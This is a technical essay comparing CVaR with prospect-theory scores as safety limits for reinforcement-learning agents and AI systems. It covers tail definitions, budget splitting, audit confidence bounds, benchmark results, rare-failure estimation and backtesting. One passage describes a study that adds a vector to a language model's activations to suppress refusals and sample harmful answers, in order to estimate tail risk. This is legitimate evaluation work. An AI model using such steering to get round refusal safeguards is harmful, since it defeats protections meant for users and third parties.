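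*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) applies CVaR to two different units in one training algorithm. The agent learns to reduce a neural network's estimate of the CVaR of its discounted future cost from the present moment. The weight on that term rises or falls with the CVaR of the total costs of recent complete episodes. The weight is based on real episode costs because a network that underestimated the tail would otherwise weaken the penalty. Only the second CVaR has the same unit as a limit on episode costs.

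### One tail or a tail at every step

The recursive construction that Majumdar and Pavone recommend can give a very different result from the CVaR of the whole episode. For example, an episode might have ten steps, each with an independent probability of 0.05 of incurring a cost of 100. The worst 5% of episodes then have an average total cost of about 225, because most of them contain two steps that incur the cost and a few contain more.

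The recursive calculation at the same α starts with the last step, whose CVaR is 100. Adding this to the cost of the ninth step and taking CVaR again gives 200. Repeating this back to the first step gives 1,000, the cost of an episode in which all ten steps fail. That happens about once in ten trillion episodes, so α = 0.05 no longer describes a share of episodes.

The recursive CVaR is sometimes less cautious than the whole-episode CVaR. For the earlier mixture of two kinds of episode, the recursive CVaR was 76 and the whole-episode CVaR was 98.4. Meeting a recursive limit therefore does not guarantee meeting the same limit on whole episodes, and a developer who reports a CVaR from a recursive method should label it as recursive.

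People use recursion because it suits dynamic programming, the standard technique for solving a decision problem one step at a time from the end. For whole-episode CVaR, the best next action can depend on the costs so far. Chapman and colleagues therefore add the largest cost so far to the agent's state. They fix s in the minimisation formula, find the best policy for that s, and search for the best s. The method is exact under their assumptions, but slow enough that their example has only a two-dimensional system.

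Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent maximising the CPT score of its total reward may also need to remember how much it has earned so far. If rewards are deterministic, it needs to know only that sum, the current state and the time. Unlike an agent that maximises expected reward, it may also need to choose some actions at random. Judging whole episodes can require this extra memory under either measure, so the memory requirement is no reason to prefer a CPT score.

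### Where α and d come from

Liu and colleagues argue that no single α is likely to suit every application and user. They recommend a small α where even rare harm may be unacceptable, as in medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management, and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less useful. They train one model for a range of α and let the user select a value when using it, but they give no rule for choosing the value for a particular deployment.

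Letting the user choose α is convenient when the user bears the harm. If a response would hurt someone else, the user has a reason to choose a larger α than that person would want, so the operator or a regulator would need to set an upper bound on α.

Experiments with simulated agents usually have a limit too, but its purpose is to make algorithms easy to compare. Keswani and colleagues use a limit of 25 on all ten of their tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots that incur costs by, for example, moving too fast or hitting obstacles. A limit of 25 is very unlikely to allow the right amount of harm for both a humanoid that runs too fast and a car that hits things.

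In the MetaDrive driving simulator, they set a limit of 0.1, with a cost of 1 for each collision or departure from the road. Even with a cost this simple, the limit is incomplete without α, because what it allows depends heavily on α. At α = 1, where CVaR is the mean, up to 10% of episodes could include a collision. At α = 0.2, the smallest tail fraction they compare, up to 2% could.

Another approach is to set the limit relative to an existing agent. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, AAAI 2023) limits the average cost to half of what an agent trained without any penalty would incur. With a relative limit, the designer doesn't have to say how much harm is acceptable, but half the baseline's harm may still be too much. A relative limit makes more sense when the baseline is a system that people already tolerate.

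Financial regulators treat α and d separately. The Basel Committee's market-risk rules for banks use a tail fraction of 2.5%, and the Swiss solvency test for insurers uses 1% over one year. Both tie the capital a firm must hold to its CVaR, so a firm with more capital can take more risk. An agent's operator could set d the same way, from its reserves or insurance cover, if money can repair the harms.

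A developer can also start from an acceptable frequency and choose α and d using the bound αd/t for non-negative costs. For example, if a cost of 1,000 or more should occur in at most one episode in 100,000, then αd can be at most 0.01, which several pairs of α and d satisfy.

| α | d | Largest cost allowed in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100 |

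The pairs give the same protection against a cost of 1,000, but the first would reject an agent for trivial costs and the last would accept one that costs 100 in every episode. Two limits would work better, one with a small α for disasters and one on the mean for everyday costs. The drawback of a small α is that estimating the average of the worst 0.01% takes a very large number of episodes.

### Adding limits together

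A CVaR limit on a whole system can be divided among its components. If the limit is 100, one team can keep its component's CVaR below 60 and another can keep its own below 40. Because CVaR is subadditive, the total then meets the limit however the two components' failures coincide, and neither team needs to know anything about the other's component. By the same rule, the total of the 10,000 daily episodes, each with a CVaR of 76, has a CVaR of at most 760,000. It is exactly 760,000 in the case where all episodes share an outcome.

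The parts must use the same α, the same cost scale and the same unit of exposure. When costs are never negative, a limit at a larger α can be converted to a looser limit at a smaller α. For example, a CVaR limit of 20 at α = 0.10 guarantees a CVaR of at most 40 at α = 0.05.

CPT certainty equivalents don't add in this way, even in the running example. Suppose its costs come from two components. A slow service costs 20 in 10% of episodes, and data loss costs another 280 in a tenth of those. At α = 0.05, the components' CVaRs are 20 and 56, which add up to 76, the CVaR of the total cost. With the 1992 parameters, their certainty equivalents are about 2.7 and 7.2, which add up to about 9.8, but that of the total cost is 10.4. If two teams split a budget of 10, each could stay within its share while the system exceeds the budget.

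The curved value function causes this shortfall. With b = 1 the two figures would add up exactly, because the same episodes are the worst for both components. The weighting function can cause a larger shortfall. Suppose exactly one of two components fails in every episode, each fails half the time, and a failure causes a loss of 100. The total is a certain loss of 100, but each component alone has a certainty equivalent of about 40.8, and the two add up to only about 81.5. This happens because the weighting function gives a 50% chance a weight of about 0.45 and a certainty a weight of 1.

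The raw loss-only scores also fail in the second case, at about 58.8 for each component against 129.5 for the whole. Each component's CVaR there is 100, and so is the total's, so a CVaR budget would be loose but safe. This is a strong practical reason to set limits in CVaR for a system whose parts come from different suppliers.

### What a CPT threshold requires

Once the developer has chosen the cost scale and unit, a CVaR limit needs only two more numbers, the tail fraction α and the limit d. A threshold on a CPT score needs at least six numbers. Some of these describe how people feel and others what a safety authority should tolerate, so different people would have to justify them.

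| Choice | What it settles | Who could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Which outcomes count as losses | The people affected, or the parties to a contract that sets a normal result |
| λ | How large a gain offsets a loss | People who would receive the gains and also bear the losses |
| b | How quickly further losses stop adding to the felt loss | Researchers who measure those people's choices |
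| g for gains and g for losses | How much extra weight rare outcomes receive | The same researchers, using probabilities as small as those of the real risks |
| Pass mark | The worst acceptable score | Whoever has the authority to accept the risk |

Lepel and Barakat assume that the utility and weighting functions are known, perhaps from domain experts, surveys or earlier studies of the users, and leave inferring preferences to future work. The assumption is fair if the goal is an agent that treats risk as its users do. But evidence that people discount large losses only explains their behaviour. It doesn't show that a regulator should discount those losses when setting a safety threshold.

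The pass mark is the hardest number to defend when it is stated as a raw score. When gains are possible, a score of zero has a natural meaning: the agent is as good as the reference point. A loss-only score reaches zero only if the agent never causes a loss, so someone has to pick a number with no obvious unit. The best way to pick it is to start from a sure loss that the affected people would accept and convert that loss to a score. With the 1992 parameters, a sure loss of 10 gives a score of about 17.1. Changing b or λ changes the score, so the authority would have to fix the parameters along with the pass mark.

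Training methods can add another parameter, ε. Lepel and Barakat's results on sampling error require a weighting function whose slope changes smoothly and stays finite, but the 1992 function is infinitely steep at zero. Lepel and Barakat therefore suggest cutting a fraction ε from each end of the curve and stretching the rest to fit. With g = 0.69 and ε = 0.01, this lowers the weight of the 1% disaster from about 4.0% to 2.5%, and the weight of a one-in-a-million outcome from about 72 in a million to less than 3 in a million.

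Smoothing the curve makes the training analysis work, but it also makes the slope at zero finite. With b = 0.88, a limit on the score therefore no longer bounds the CVaR, just as with Rieger and Wang's cubic weighting function. Lepel and Barakat assume bounded rewards, so the worst cost in their setting is finite. But a developer who relies on the score to protect against very large losses should check which version of the curve the software uses.

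### Agents trained on each objective

In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) trained agents on CPT, CVaR and average reward in the same task. A simulated robot had to cross a space full of moving pedestrians, earning up to 1 for progress towards its goal and losing 0.02 per unit of time. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, hit someone or ran out of time. A collision had no penalty of its own, but it stopped the robot from earning more.

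They first trained a neural network to maximise average reward. They then froze all but its last layer and retrained that layer separately for each objective, because their method of estimating gradients works poorly with many parameters. The CVaR agent maximised its average reward over the worst 25% of episodes. Each agent then made 5,000 test runs among 10 pedestrians, as in training, and another 5,000 among 11 to 15. In the table, a higher 1% quantile means the worst runs had higher rewards.

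| Objective | Mean reward, 10 pedestrians | 1% quantile, 10 pedestrians | Runs that reached the goal, 10 pedestrians | 1% quantile, 11–15 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% | −0.020 |
| Average reward | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% | −0.066 |
| CPT | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% | −0.123 |

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that training an agent on CPT rather than average reward makes poor outcomes less frequent and the best outcomes slightly worse. The CPT agent moved more slowly and deliberately and got further before colliding. In the denser crowds, it still reached the goal more often than the average-reward agent (24.0% against 18.8%), but its 1% quantile was worse, so its advantage in the extreme tail did not hold outside the training conditions.

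The CVaR agent's results reflect the reward more than they reflect CVaR. The agent had the best 1% quantile in both tests but almost never reached the goal. Its runs were also the shortest on average, so most of them probably ended in collisions. Under this reward, the worst result is to spend a long time making no progress, and an early collision avoids that. The average-reward agent's 1% quantile even improved in the denser crowds, where the agent reached the goal less often. With an explicit cost for hitting a pedestrian, the CVaR agent might have behaved quite differently.

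Markowitz and colleagues also gave the CPT agent a hand-set reference point, which the CVaR agent did not have. They put it at half the distance to the goal, with a time allowance that grew as the robot advanced, so that the robot would not gain by running into someone quickly. They credit most of the improvement to the shape of the value function near that point and think the weighting of rare outcomes may have played a small role. So the experiment is better evidence that a well-chosen reference point helps than that prospect theory's treatment of rare events does.

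In their AAAI paper, Markowitz and colleagues compared a broader set of weighting functions but did not include CVaR. They used two kinds of simulated robot on three tasks in OpenAI's Safety Gym, with five random seeds for each. The objectives were average reward, CPT in its 1992 form, and "pessimistic" and "optimistic" versions of a function from insurance pricing, w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η). Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, p is counted from the worst episode upward, and a positive η gives bad episodes more weight.

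The pessimistic version did best. It earned more total reward at a lower cost than two standard algorithms in all six environments, with η = 0.5 in five of them and η = 0.25 in the sixth. When all the algorithms had to meet the same limit on average cost, it earned the most reward in every environment. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that focusing on bad episodes makes the agent explore more and keep working on its weaknesses.

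This successful objective is closer to CVaR than to prospect theory. It has no reference point and no curved value function. When η is positive, its weighting function is concave, so it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. In the running example, with η = 0.5, its value is about 13.8, well below the CVaR of 76 at α = 0.05, because it gives substantial weight to ordinary episodes. That weighting may also explain why it avoids the paralysis of an agent that learns only from its worst runs.

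Lepel and Barakat derive a formula for the gradient of the CPT score, so a training algorithm no longer has to estimate it by perturbing the network's parameters. This removes one of the obstacles that shaped the 2021 experiment. The number of sampled episodes needed for their estimate grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Researchers could use the formula to train whole networks on CPT and compare them with CVaR agents again, this time with an explicit cost for collisions.

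## Checking a limit from observed episodes

The CVaR of 76 in the running example comes from known probabilities, but an auditor usually has only a record of episodes and must estimate CVaR from it. The auditor runs n episodes under the conditions that the limit covers, sorts their costs, and averages the αn highest. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the estimate is the average of the 50 highest costs.

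In the running example, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many disasters occur. With no disasters among 1,000 episodes, the estimate is about 20, and each disaster adds 5.6. An audit with 5 disasters gives 48, and one with 15 gives 104. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 18.

Rarer disasters are harder to detect. The agent that costs 3,800 in 0.1% of episodes also has a CVaR of 76, but about 90% of audits with 100 episodes and 37% of audits with 1,000 episodes would record no disaster and estimate the CVaR at zero.

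### An upper bound on CVaR

Before approving an agent, an auditor needs an upper bound that the true CVaR is unlikely to exceed. *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) proves that, for costs within a known range, the chance that the usual estimate is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the number of episodes. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives a different bound, which an auditor can calculate by hand.

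The true probability of exceeding some cost may be higher than the recorded share of episodes that exceeded it. With confidence 1 − δ, the difference is at most

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

for every cost at once, provided that δ is at most 0.5. The auditor assumes the worst by taking a share ε of the cheapest episodes, raising their cost to M, the largest cost possible, and calculating CVaR again. The result is the upper bound. The table applies it at 95% confidence to samples that match the running example exactly, so the estimate is 76 in every row.

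| Episodes | ε | Upper bound if M = 300 | Upper bound if M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.87% | 293 | 7,801 |
| 10,000 | 1.22% | 145 | 2,519 |
| 100,000 | 0.39% | 98 | 848 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 83 | 320 |

An agent whose true CVaR is exactly 76 will therefore almost never pass an audit against a limit of 76. The developer has to build an agent safer than the limit requires, by a larger margin if the audit is shorter.

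Neither published bound is always better. Brown's requires a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply to the lumpy costs of the running example. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound has no such requirement, but its margin grows faster as the tail narrows, in proportion to 1/α rather than 1/√α (Thomas, 2020, *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*). Cutting α from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies their margin by 100 and Brown's by 10. In their experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found their upper bound significantly tighter in most cases.

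Much of the looseness in the table comes from using the same ε for common and rare costs, although a sample determines the frequency of a rare event more precisely than ε implies. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) bounds CVaR and related measures with the Berk-Jones statistic, which suits extreme tails. Older bounds have the full range of costs under a square root. For costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) essentially replaces that range with the CVaR itself. If M is 10,000 and the CVaR is 76, this shrinks the square-root term to about 9% of its former size.

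The bound is even tighter if the auditor knows more about the possible costs. Suppose the auditor knows that an episode can cost only 0, 20 or 300. After seeing 10 disasters in 1,000 episodes, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the disaster probability is at most about 1.7% and the CVaR is at most about 115. The general method gave a bound of 293 for the same record.

### The largest possible cost

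An agent can have a high CVaR even if it has caused no harm in any observed episode. If it completes 1,000 independent episodes without harm, its failure rate p could still be about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing the same record: (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05. If a failure can cause a harm of M = 10,000 and the CVaR averages over the worst 5% of episodes (α = 0.05), the CVaR could be as high as 0.003 × 10,000/0.05 = 600.

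Unless costs have a maximum, no number of harmless episodes can put a bound on CVaR. An agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 without harm. If each failure costs a billion, the agent's CVaR is 200,000. A larger failure cost would raise the CVaR without changing what the auditor is likely to observe.

An agent with a clean record needs about 3M/(αd) harmless episodes to pass a limit of d with 95% confidence. For d = 76 and α = 0.05, this is about 235 episodes if M is 300, about 7,900 if M is 10,000, and about 790,000 if M is a million. The developer and auditor should therefore agree on M before testing, and the developer should have to justify it with something like a spending cap or a physical limit. They should not use the largest cost in the record as M, because the audit is supposed to guard against costs that have not occurred yet.

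It is easy to confuse which end of the cost range a bound depends on. Thomas and Learned-Miller wrote in their published paper that their upper bound did not depend on the maximum cost and therefore did well when very large costs were possible but rare. After a reader, Joe Vincent, noticed the mistake, Thomas corrected the passage to say that the bound does not depend on the minimum cost.

Other researchers replace the maximum cost with an assumption about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers unbounded costs with light tails, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given cost falls at least exponentially as that cost rises. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also allows heavy tails if the auditor can put an upper limit on a moment of the cost, such as its mean square. Its method cuts off extreme observations before averaging.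 In the example of 1,000 harmless episodes, a limit of 300,000 on the mean square gives the same CVaR bound of 600 as a maximum of 10,000. But the auditor cannot confirm either limit from harmless episodes and still needs outside evidence.

Simulators raise a similar problem. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one distribution using another that is close to it. Suppose a simulator may understate the probability of exceeding any given cost by up to one percentage point. With M = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the true CVaR could be almost 2,000 higher than the simulated CVaR, however many episodes the simulator runs.

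The bounds also assume that episodes are independent. If one fault can affect all of a day's episodes, 1,000 episodes from that day may be little more informative than one. An auditor should sample episodes across the days, users and software versions that the limit covers.

### Tails in a safety benchmark

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, audited agents in Safety-Gymnasium in this way. They trained five standard algorithms, all designed to limit the average cost, on three tasks in which a simulated robot navigates among hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation in a step adds 1 to the cost, and the budget for the whole episode is 25. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes with a new layout every time, averaged the ten highest costs to estimate the CVaR at α = 0.1, and compared the result with the same budget.

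The table gives their averages over one to four training runs. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Algorithm and task | Mean reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
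| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

Across the nine entries, the worst tenth of episodes had a mean cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO fits the paper's title, with a mean cost within the budget over all episodes and a tail far above it. The other eight entries exceed the budget on average too, and seven of them do so even without their worst tenth of episodes. For those seven, one hardly needs CVaR to see that the agent is unsafe. A later experiment on the PointPush1 task gives two more examples like CPO. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, and Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204.

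Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether stricter training could bring the tail within the budget without making the agent useless. They tried four approaches on PointGoal1. The first used a network that predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and the second showed the agent how much of its budget remained. The third raised the penalty on cost according to the ten most recent training episodes, and the fourth estimated the tail of future costs separately for each state and action. With all four, the reward fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The last two approaches also failed on PointButton1, where the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

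Tightening worked much better in locomotion tasks, where a simulated body must run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC penalises the predicted average of the worst quarter of future costs and tries actions that look promising for both reward and cost. It met the tail budget in every training run on three of the four tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. The other run on that task had a CVaR of 28.3.

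But staying within the budget did not require an objective based on CVaR. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost instead was also within the budget on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. Some ordinary algorithms were too, when trained with a lower budget for the mean. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had an average CVaR of 597 over three runs with the usual budget of 25. With a training budget of 10, it had a CVaR of zero and a mean reward of 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. On Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian both had a CVaR of zero and higher rewards than OQ-SAC with a training budget of 5. Each of these lower-budget results comes from one training run, and none of the budgets tried made PPO-Lagrangian safe on HalfCheetah.

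Tetteh and Fleming think the difference depends on whether an agent can often be safe and successful in the same episode. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all of its HalfCheetah episodes and still earned high rewards. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and successful. Their explanation is plausible, but every task with a controlled tail was a locomotion task, so some other difference between locomotion tasks and the others could be responsible.

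They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one training run for each number. With one, four, eight and sixteen hazards, the CVaR was 41, 82, 177 and 397. With two hazards it was 116, higher than with four, even though the agent stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 episodes. The six unsafe episodes must therefore have had an average cost of at least 177. Judged only by its share of safe episodes, this agent would look better than the one with a single hazard, which was safe in 90% of episodes but had a much lower CVaR.

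Tetteh and Fleming list the small number of tail episodes as a limitation. Ten episodes are enough to support some of their conclusions but not others. Their conclusions about the seven entries with high costs throughout do not depend on the tail episodes, but the CPO result does. The average of the worst tenth of a sample is, on average, no higher than the true CVaR, so by Markov's inequality, if the true CVaR were 25 or less, the chance of measuring 139 or more would be at most 18%. The true chance is probably much lower, but calculating it would require the individual costs. Brown's formula for this direction, which *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) restates, gives no useful bound here, because with 100 episodes, α = 0.1 and costs between 0 and 1,000, its margin is about 1,224, more than the whole range of costs.

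Ten tail episodes are weak evidence that an agent is safe. In a locomotion task the largest possible cost is 1,000, one for each step. After 100 episodes without any cost, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 could be as high as 295. Each trained agent would need about 1,200 episodes without any cost to show, with 95% confidence, that its CVaR is within 25. The locomotion results are good reason to prefer one training method over another, but they don't establish that the agents are safe.

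### Spending a test budget on rare failures

When failures are rare, random testing wastes most of its budget on harmless episodes. Two methods from 2026 direct more of the budget towards failures and then correct for this oversampling.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They first asked five small open models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74.0% of the questions received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

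Their method, importance sampling, avoids drawing 10,000 answers. They make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample answers from this unsafe version. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the unsafe version. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

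Angell and colleagues needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. If every harmful answer has a loss of M and every other answer has a loss of zero, an auditor can convert the estimated probability p of a harmful answer into a CVaR of pM/α, as long as p is at most α. But the auditor needs access to the model's activations and probabilities, which a developer may not give to outsiders. The estimate can also be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model produces. Each estimate applies to one wording of one query, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

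*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating CVaR directly in systems that an auditor can restart from any step, such as a simulator or a chain of language-model calls. The method first runs a small pilot that tests every step equally. It uses the pilot results to calculate how much each step's outcome would change the estimated CVaR, then assigns more of the remaining tests to the steps where that effect varies most.

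This can save a lot of testing. In one theoretical example, the agent visits ten steps equally often, and all ten have the same mean and variance of reward, but only one can push a result into the worst tenth. With many tests, the best allocation of tests among the steps has one tenth of the mean squared error of testing all ten equally. On CliffWalking, a simple navigation task, the method had 76% less error than running complete episodes with the same amount of testing. In financial question-answering with six model calls per run, complete runs had 2.4 to 3.4 times as much error as a more cautious version of the method.

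A short pilot may miss a rare but important outcome, and the method would then give too little of the allocation to the step that causes it. The more cautious version therefore bases half of the allocation on how often the agent reaches each step. This helps only if the agent reaches the dangerous step often enough in the pilot. The accuracy guarantees also assume a fixed system and a growing number of tests, and they do not hold uniformly as failures become rarer. An auditor looking for a one-in-a-million failure can't rely on the pilot to find it.

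Bourigault and colleagues also identify a case in which targeting the tail makes no difference. If the fraction of episodes with any cost is below α, the worst fraction α of episodes includes every costly one, so CVaR equals the mean cost divided by α. The best way to estimate the mean is then also the best way to estimate CVaR.

### Estimating a prospect-theoretic score

Prashanth and colleagues' CPT estimator also sorts the sample first. For losses, it converts each cost to felt value and gives the i-th worst of n episodes the weight w(i/n) − w((i − 1)/n). With 1,000 episodes and the 1992 parameters, the worst episode gets a weight of about 0.0084 and the second worst about 0.0051, compared with 0.001 each in an ordinary average. If the sample matches the running example exactly, the estimate is −17.6, as before.

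Prashanth and colleagues prove that the estimate converges and give the number of episodes needed for an error of at most ε in the score. If the weighting function has a finite slope everywhere, this number grows as ε^−2, the usual rate for averages. If the function is infinitely steep at zero, like the 1992 one, the number grows as ε^(−2/g), which is about ε^−2.9 for losses (g = 0.69) and ε^−3.3 for gains (g = 0.61). Reducing the error tenfold would then take about 790 times as many episodes for losses, compared with 100 times at the usual rate.

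These slower rates guarantee the accuracy but may be more pessimistic than necessary. For a single loss with a small probability p, the recorded frequency is typically off by about √(p/n), and the weighting function's slope at p is about 0.69 × p^−0.31. The error in the weight is therefore roughly 0.69 × p^0.19/√n, which shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate and does not grow as p falls. In the running example, the score is proportionally a little steadier than CVaR, so the slow rate is a weak reason to prefer CVaR. When 1,000 episodes contain 5 or 15 disasters instead of 10, the certainty equivalent changes from 10.4 to about 7.4 or 12.9, while CVaR changes from 76 to 48 or 104.

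The prospect-theory score also needs a maximum cost, and Prashanth and colleagues assume that felt values are bounded when they derive their sample sizes. After 1,000 harmless episodes with M = 10,000, a failure rate of 0.3% would give the agent the same score as a sure loss of about 102 under the 1992 parameters. Doubling M doubles both this figure and the bound on CVaR. An auditor can use the same upper bounds on the probabilities for both measures, because a higher probability of any loss can only make the loss-only score worse.

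A greater difficulty for a CPT audit is that the auditor and developer must agree on the parameters, the reference point and the treatment of the curve near zero. Changing g from 0.83 to 0.55 raises the certainty equivalent of the running example from 6.0 to 17.3, so two auditors with the same record could disagree about whether the agent passes, and more testing would not settle it. A developer who publishes the individual costs as well as the score would at least let others recalculate it.

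### Ranking and testing forecasts

Banks and their regulators use a related procedure called backtesting. A bank forecasts its risk every day, and the regulator compares the forecasts with what happens afterwards. An operator could similarly update an agent's CVaR forecast as users and tasks change, and compare each forecast with the episodes that follow.

Statisticians rank competing forecasts with a scoring function, which gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Squared error works for the mean because the true mean has the lowest average penalty. A measure is elicitable if some scoring function makes its true value the unique best forecast. Tilmann Gneiting pointed out in 2011 that CVaR is not elicitable.

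The earlier mixture of two kinds of episode shows why. Both kinds, the running example and a certain cost of 76, have a CVaR of 76 at α = 0.05. If a scoring function worked for CVaR, 76 would be the best forecast for each kind, and therefore for an even mixture of the two, because the average penalty for the mixture is the average of the two penalties. But the mixture's CVaR is 98.4, so no such function exists.

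The two kinds have different VaRs, 20 and 76, so the argument fails if each forecaster must report VaR and CVaR together. Fissler and Ziegel, in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), proved that the pair is elicitable. For positive CVaRs, one suitable penalty for a forecast VaR of v and a forecast CVaR of r, after an episode that costs C, is

(1/r) × (v + max(C − v, 0)/α) + ln r.

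Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise the average of the expression in the second pair of brackets, so the best v is VaR and the minimum is CVaR. With v set to VaR, the average penalty is CVaR/r + ln r, which is lowest when r equals CVaR. In the running example, the correct forecast of 20 and 76 has an average penalty of about 5.33. The shortcut's forecast of 20 and 48 would average about 5.45, so it would lose the comparison in the long run.

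Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely argued in 2014 that CVaR can be backtested, although some people had taken Gneiting's result to mean that it couldn't. They said that elicitability matters for ranking forecasts, whereas a regulator mostly needs to test whether one bank's forecast is adequate. One of their tests adds up the losses beyond VaR and compares the total with the amount the forecasts imply. They also proposed a scoring function for VaR and CVaR together. Their argument seems right, and the confidence bounds earlier in this section also test a CVaR limit without a scoring function.

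A newer test lets the auditor check continuously instead of choosing the number of episodes in advance. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as betting against the reported risk. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each episode. If the reported VaR is v and the reported CVaR is r, a suitable bet pays max(C − v, 0)/(α(r − v)) per unit staked. If both reported values are correct, the average payment is 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however long the auditor continues.

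Suppose the developer of the running example reports a VaR of 20 and, using the shortcut, a CVaR of 48. A disaster then pays 200 per unit staked. If the auditor stakes 0.5% of the money on every episode, each disaster roughly doubles the money, and every other episode loses 0.5% of it. The auditor would typically reach 20 units after about 1,500 episodes and could then reject the report.

An incorrect VaR can make this test reject a correct CVaR. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the need for a VaR forecast by calculating the auditor's money under every VaR path that its model allows and keeping the lowest amount. This protects an honest developer from such false rejections, but it can delay the detection of a CVaR report that is too low.

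The Basel rules base a bank's capital on its CVaR but still test its models with VaR. The current text, published by the Bank for International Settlements, requires banks to calculate CVaR daily. The test in its backtesting chapter compares a one-day VaR, at a tail fraction of 1% for the bank as a whole, with the gains and losses of the previous 12 months. A day counts as an exception if either the actual loss or the loss calculated for a hypothetical portfolio exceeds the VaR. With about 250 trading days a year, a correct model should average 2.5 exceptions a year on either measure of loss.

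Counting exceptions is simple, but like VaR, it ignores the size of the losses. An operator who copies the Basel approach for an agent should therefore also test the average excess over VaR.

CPT scores are not elicitable either, at least with the usual curves. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) proves that a measure that only reweights cumulative probabilities can be elicitable only if it is the mean or a quantile. A loss-only CPT score with linear value is a measure of this kind. Allowing gains as well as losses doesn't make the score elicitable, because a measure that fails on some set of distributions also fails on any larger set (*Coherence and elicitability*, 2013). In *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), Kou and Peng reach a similar result for a class based on rank-dependent preferences, in which only four kinds of measure meet a necessary condition for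 elicitability.

The curved value function doesn't make a scoring function possible either. Under the 1992 parameters, the running example and a sure loss of 10.36 have the same score, but an even mixture of the two has a certainty equivalent of about 10.50. The difference is small, but any difference rules out a scoring function.

Asking for more information can solve the problem for some scores, as it does for CVaR. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) gives the simple example of the variance, which is not elicitable alone but is elicitable together with the mean. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) reports a similar result by Fissler and Ziegel, that any weighted average of finitely many CVaRs is elicitable together with the VaR at each tail fraction. This covers loss-only scores with linear value and a concave weighting function made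 of straight segments.

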